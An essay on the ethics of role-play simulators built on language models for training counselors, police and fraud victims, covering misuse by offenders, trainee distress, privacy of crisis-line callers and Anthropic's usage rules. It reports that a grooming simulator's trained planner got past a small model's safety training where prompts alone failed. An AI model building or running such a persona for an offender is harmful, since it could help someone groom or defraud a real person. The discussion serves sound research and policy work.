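A simulator can do harm even if the persona never appears outside the role-play. An offender could use a skilled manipulator persona against a real person. A trainee could come away badly shaken, or practice a mistake until it becomes a habit. The simulator can also wrong the people whose illness or abuse it portrays, some of whom unknowingly supplied the words it uses.

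### What would an offender gain?

The risk from releasing a simulator depends on how much it adds to what offenders can already do, and general-purpose chatbots already help people deceive. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms have used the company's Claude models to run fake accounts and invented news sites.

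The fraud simulator that Deng and colleagues tested on older adults probably adds little to this risk. They took its warning signs from 103 cases that news outlets, banks and public authorities had already publicized, and some participants thought the simulated scammer was less skilled than a real one. The researchers' decision to publish their prompts with the paper seems reasonable, and it lets other teachers check and adapt the exercise.

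The case for withholding the grooming simulator that An and colleagues built is stronger. They ran 100 simulated conversations with each version of the system. A small, openly available model reached the last of six stages of grooming in 14 conversations when it had only written instructions, in 53 when the instructions included three examples, and in 95 when it used the trained planner. An and colleagues attribute some of the failures of the prompted versions to safety training, so the full system might give an offender something that an ordinary chatbot wouldn't.

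It's unclear how much the simulator would help with a real child, because the same small model played the teenager and the chat logs used for training date from the mid-2000s. Newer general-purpose models may also sustain a long conversation with less help. But underestimating the risk would hurt children, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

An and colleagues therefore plan to release only some of their code and data, with the sensitive material removed. Researchers and institutions can apply for more, but must prove who they are. The paper also leaves out parts needed to rebuild the system. These restrictions make the results hard for outsiders to check. Checking applicants' identities also doesn't establish what they will do with the files or how well they will guard them.

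Other simulators are less worrying. *Beyond Prompt* includes the method and settings for its simulated patients with cognitive impairment, but a persona with memory problems is of little use to most offenders. ISEDA's domestic abuse simulator is also fairly safe to share, because its dialogue is prepared in advance and it can't write messages tailored to a new target. A simulated victim that responds freely needs more caution, because an offender could practise on it.

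Developers also don't have to choose between releasing everything and releasing nothing:

| What the developer releases | What an outsider gets | What still limits misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A paper | The design and evidence of how well it works | The work of building the system and finding data |
| A prompt | A character to try in other models | Those models' safety training, and monitoring by any company that hosts them |
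| A dataset | Material for training a model, and possibly real people's private words | The skill and computing power that training takes |
| Trained weights | A working simulator on the outsider's own computer | Very little |

A published prompt may become more useful to an offender over time, because people can run it on stronger models. If a persona manipulates well, its developer could let approved users talk to it on the developer's own servers instead of publishing the prompt. Those users could still copy the persona's messages, but the developer could watch for misuse and cut off access.

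### Distress and bad habits

When Deng and colleagues interviewed their participants, one who had faced the simulated scammer said, "He was trying to scam me and I felt unhappy." Another worried that anyone who kept chatting would end up believing the scammer. Some helpers felt let down when they couldn't persuade the simulated victim. These reactions don't seem to have spoiled the exercise for most people, since enjoyment ratings did not differ significantly between those who took part in a simulation and those who only read about fraud.

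Simulations of suicide or child abuse are likely to be harder on trainees than simulations of an investment scam. In *Associations between emotions and psychophysiological states and confirmation bias in question formulation*, Segal, Bakaitytė and colleagues (2023) recorded the facial expressions, heart rate and skin response of 60 psychology students as each interviewed two computer-animated children about suspected sexual abuse. Students who found the children more real had stronger emotional reactions overall, as did those who were generally more emotional about the subject. Making a simulator more realistic may therefore also make it more upsetting.

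The students also showed more anger just before asking closed questions, such as whether a particular man had hurt the child, than before asking the open questions that guidelines recommend. The anger may not have caused the closed questions, because a student who had already decided that the child was abused might both get angry and try to confirm it. Closed questions also tended to follow a lower heart rate and higher skin resistance, which are usually signs of calm. Teachers should still look out for the pattern, because a trainee who gets no feedback could practice asking leading questions whenever she is angry.

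None of this shows whether the distress lasts. Segal and colleagues cite a report that professionals who analyze video evidence of violent crimes can relive what they saw for weeks or months. Half an hour with a simulated patient is much milder than that. The trials of simulated patients mostly measured skill, confidence and satisfaction, so they provide little evidence about distress. Actors who play difficult patients seem to recover within days, but they know what is coming, and trainees often don't.

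Avoiding distressing practice has drawbacks too. Wang, Supekar and Yang report in *Synthetic LLM Patients for the Training of Crisis Counselors* that about 60% of crisis counselors leave within three months, and that many don't know what a crisis call sounds like until they take one. A trainee who finds a simulated suicidal caller upsetting can stop and talk to someone, which she can't do during a real call.

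### Protecting people who practice

The simplest protection is to tell students what a case is about before they open it. A student whose brother killed himself should be able to choose another case without explaining why. Students should also know that they are talking to a language model. A course doesn't need to hide this, though an experiment may. Deng and colleagues told participants that the exercise was about fraud but didn't mention the language model until afterward, to avoid influencing their reactions.

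Users also need a way to stop the simulation. A set phrase, like the one in Castañeda's counseling class, works only if the model responds to it, and some models in Ghate and colleagues' game often failed to respond to players' safety signals. A button that makes the program end the session, whatever the model is writing, would be more reliable.

Supervision is harder to provide at scale. A researcher stayed with each of Deng and colleagues' participants, ready to end the session if GPT-4o wrote anything unintended. That never happened in the main study's 146 conversations with the model. The true rate of such incidents is therefore very likely below about 2%, but a service that held 10,000 conversations could still have up to 200.

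For larger programs, Deng and colleagues suggest having a second model check the replies, or asking community staff or relatives to sit in. Relatives would be a poor choice for someone practicing against a controlling partner, because the relative sitting in might be that partner. Even practicing alone could be dangerous if the partner checks the person's phone and finds the conversation. A domestic abuse service could reduce this risk by offering the practice on its own premises and devices.

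Filters can catch some harmful output. In its experiments with people, *Beyond Prompt* used a list of forbidden words to mask offensive replies and flag them for review, but it warns that such a list offers only partial protection. In its check of conversations with simulated patients at higher severity settings, a filter based on a language model caught every harmful reply.

After a difficult session, a supervisor should ask how the trainee is feeling before discussing her performance. If she froze when a simulated client threatened to kill himself, she may need to hear that freezing is common before she can use any advice. An automatic score of 4 out of 10 at that moment could convince her that she is unfit for the work. The supervisor can also correct false lessons, for example by explaining that a real client might have taken much longer to calm down.

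### The people behind the characters

Wang and colleagues built their simulated callers from 1.7 million messages to and from an Indian crisis line on WhatsApp. GPT-4o replaced names, dates and places, then extracted each caller's background, problem and way of writing. The prompts also contained real messages. To make it harder to identify anyone, the researchers sampled five people who had the same problem and were of similar age or the same gender, then used the first fifth of one person's conversation, the second fifth of another's, and so on.

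Twenty-four of the crisis line's counselors tried the simulated callers and rated their usefulness for training new counselors at 4.19 out of 5. Real messages may have contributed to the rating, but the study didn't test a version without them.

The mixing prevents a reader from following one caller's whole story, but a caller or her husband might still recognize her words from a fifth of a conversation. GPT-4o also removed the names, so an outside company's model presumably processed the messages with the names still in them. The paper's main text does not mention whether callers consented. Someone who wrote to a crisis line for help may be dismayed to learn that her messages now prompt a chatbot.

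A crisis line could wait until callers are safe before asking for consent to use their conversations, and make clear that refusing won't affect any future help. It would collect fewer conversations, and the callers who agreed might not be typical. That seems acceptable for a training tool, which needs a few dozen convincing callers rather than a representative sample. If a developer wants to fine-tune a model on the messages, the crisis line should tell callers so when it asks for consent, because a fine-tuned model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data and callers can't easily have their words removed from its weights.

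*Beyond Prompt* avoids most of these problems. Its steering vectors came from synthetic dialogues, and its developers based the patients' backgrounds on sample medical reports from a public website, which had already removed or changed names and dates. They then removed any remaining identifying details and released none of the original text. An and colleagues used real offenders' chat logs, but the offenders were chatting with decoys, so the system didn't reuse an abused child's messages.

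Synthetic material protects individuals' privacy, but simulated patients can still harm people with an illness as a group by reproducing stereotypes about them. People with an illness have reason to object if future clinicians learn about it from a caricature. Developers could reduce this risk by involving patients and survivors in the design.

These projects relied mostly on professionals to check the characters. Counselors helped define the callers' problems, a police officer reviewed the fraud material, and online safety experts read the grooming conversations. Deng and colleagues also tried their exercise on nine older adults, who found the text too small on phones and got tired when sessions lasted more than half an hour. The researchers changed the text size and session length before the main study.

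People who have lived through what a simulator portrays would probably notice flaws that other reviewers miss. A survivor of domestic abuse might point out that the simulated partner is never kind, when her own partner's kindness was the reason she stayed. Developers should ask for this advice while they can still change the character. They should also pay survivors for it and not expect them to read hundreds of distressing transcripts.

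### What do Anthropic's rules allow?

Developers who build a simulator on a commercial model must also follow the provider's rules, which vary by company. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, prohibits several things that a realistic difficult persona might do. The policy doesn't discuss clinical or police training, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| Persona | What the policy prohibits | Probable effect on training |
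|---|---|---|
| Suicidal patient | Promoting or glamorizing self-harm, or asking for methods | Acceptable if the conversation avoids methods |
| Patient with an eating disorder | Content that promotes eating disorders, or requests for methods | Acceptable with care, since a realistic patient may praise thinness |
| Abusive partner | Bullying, humiliating or intimidating people | Unclear, because the trainee has agreed to it |
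| Scammer | Generating content for scams | Unclear, because the same messages could deceive a real person |
| Adult grooming a child | Sexualizing minors, including in fiction or role-play | Prohibited if the conversation sexualizes the child |

Anthropic makes no general exception for professional training, though it makes some for other work, such as authorized security research. It also runs programs through which cybersecurity and life science users can apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar program for clinical and police trainers would help a school that needs a model to play a convincing abuser, and would let Anthropic verify that the school is real.

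A developer needs permission to train another model on Claude's output, and this rule could cover fine-tuning a simulated patient on dialogues Claude wrote. Deliberately getting Claude to produce harmful output also requires permission, so a developer planning to test Claude with hostile simulated users should ask first. If Claude grades an exam that determines graduation or a license, a qualified person must review the grade and the student must know that AI produced it. The exam rule doesn't appear to cover practice feedback.

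Since November the policy has also banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Anthropic's models. The ban still seems to allow tests in which a simulated user insults a chatbot for twenty turns, and exercises in which a trainee loses her temper with a simulated client. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company says the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (2026) reports that the announcement exempts "dark creative themes, or model testing and research". Training isn't on that list, but it has an obvious purpose.

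Anthropic enforces the ban with a feature that lets Claude end a conversation. The company introduced the feature in 2025 as a last resort for when refusing and changing the subject had failed. Goa adds that Claude won't use it if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others. A simulated suicidal user should therefore be able to keep talking, even if that user is also abusive.

A provider's policy covers only what people do with its models. Counseling schools and the profession have to set the other rules, such as how to ask a client for a transcript and what to do for a student who is still upset the next morning.
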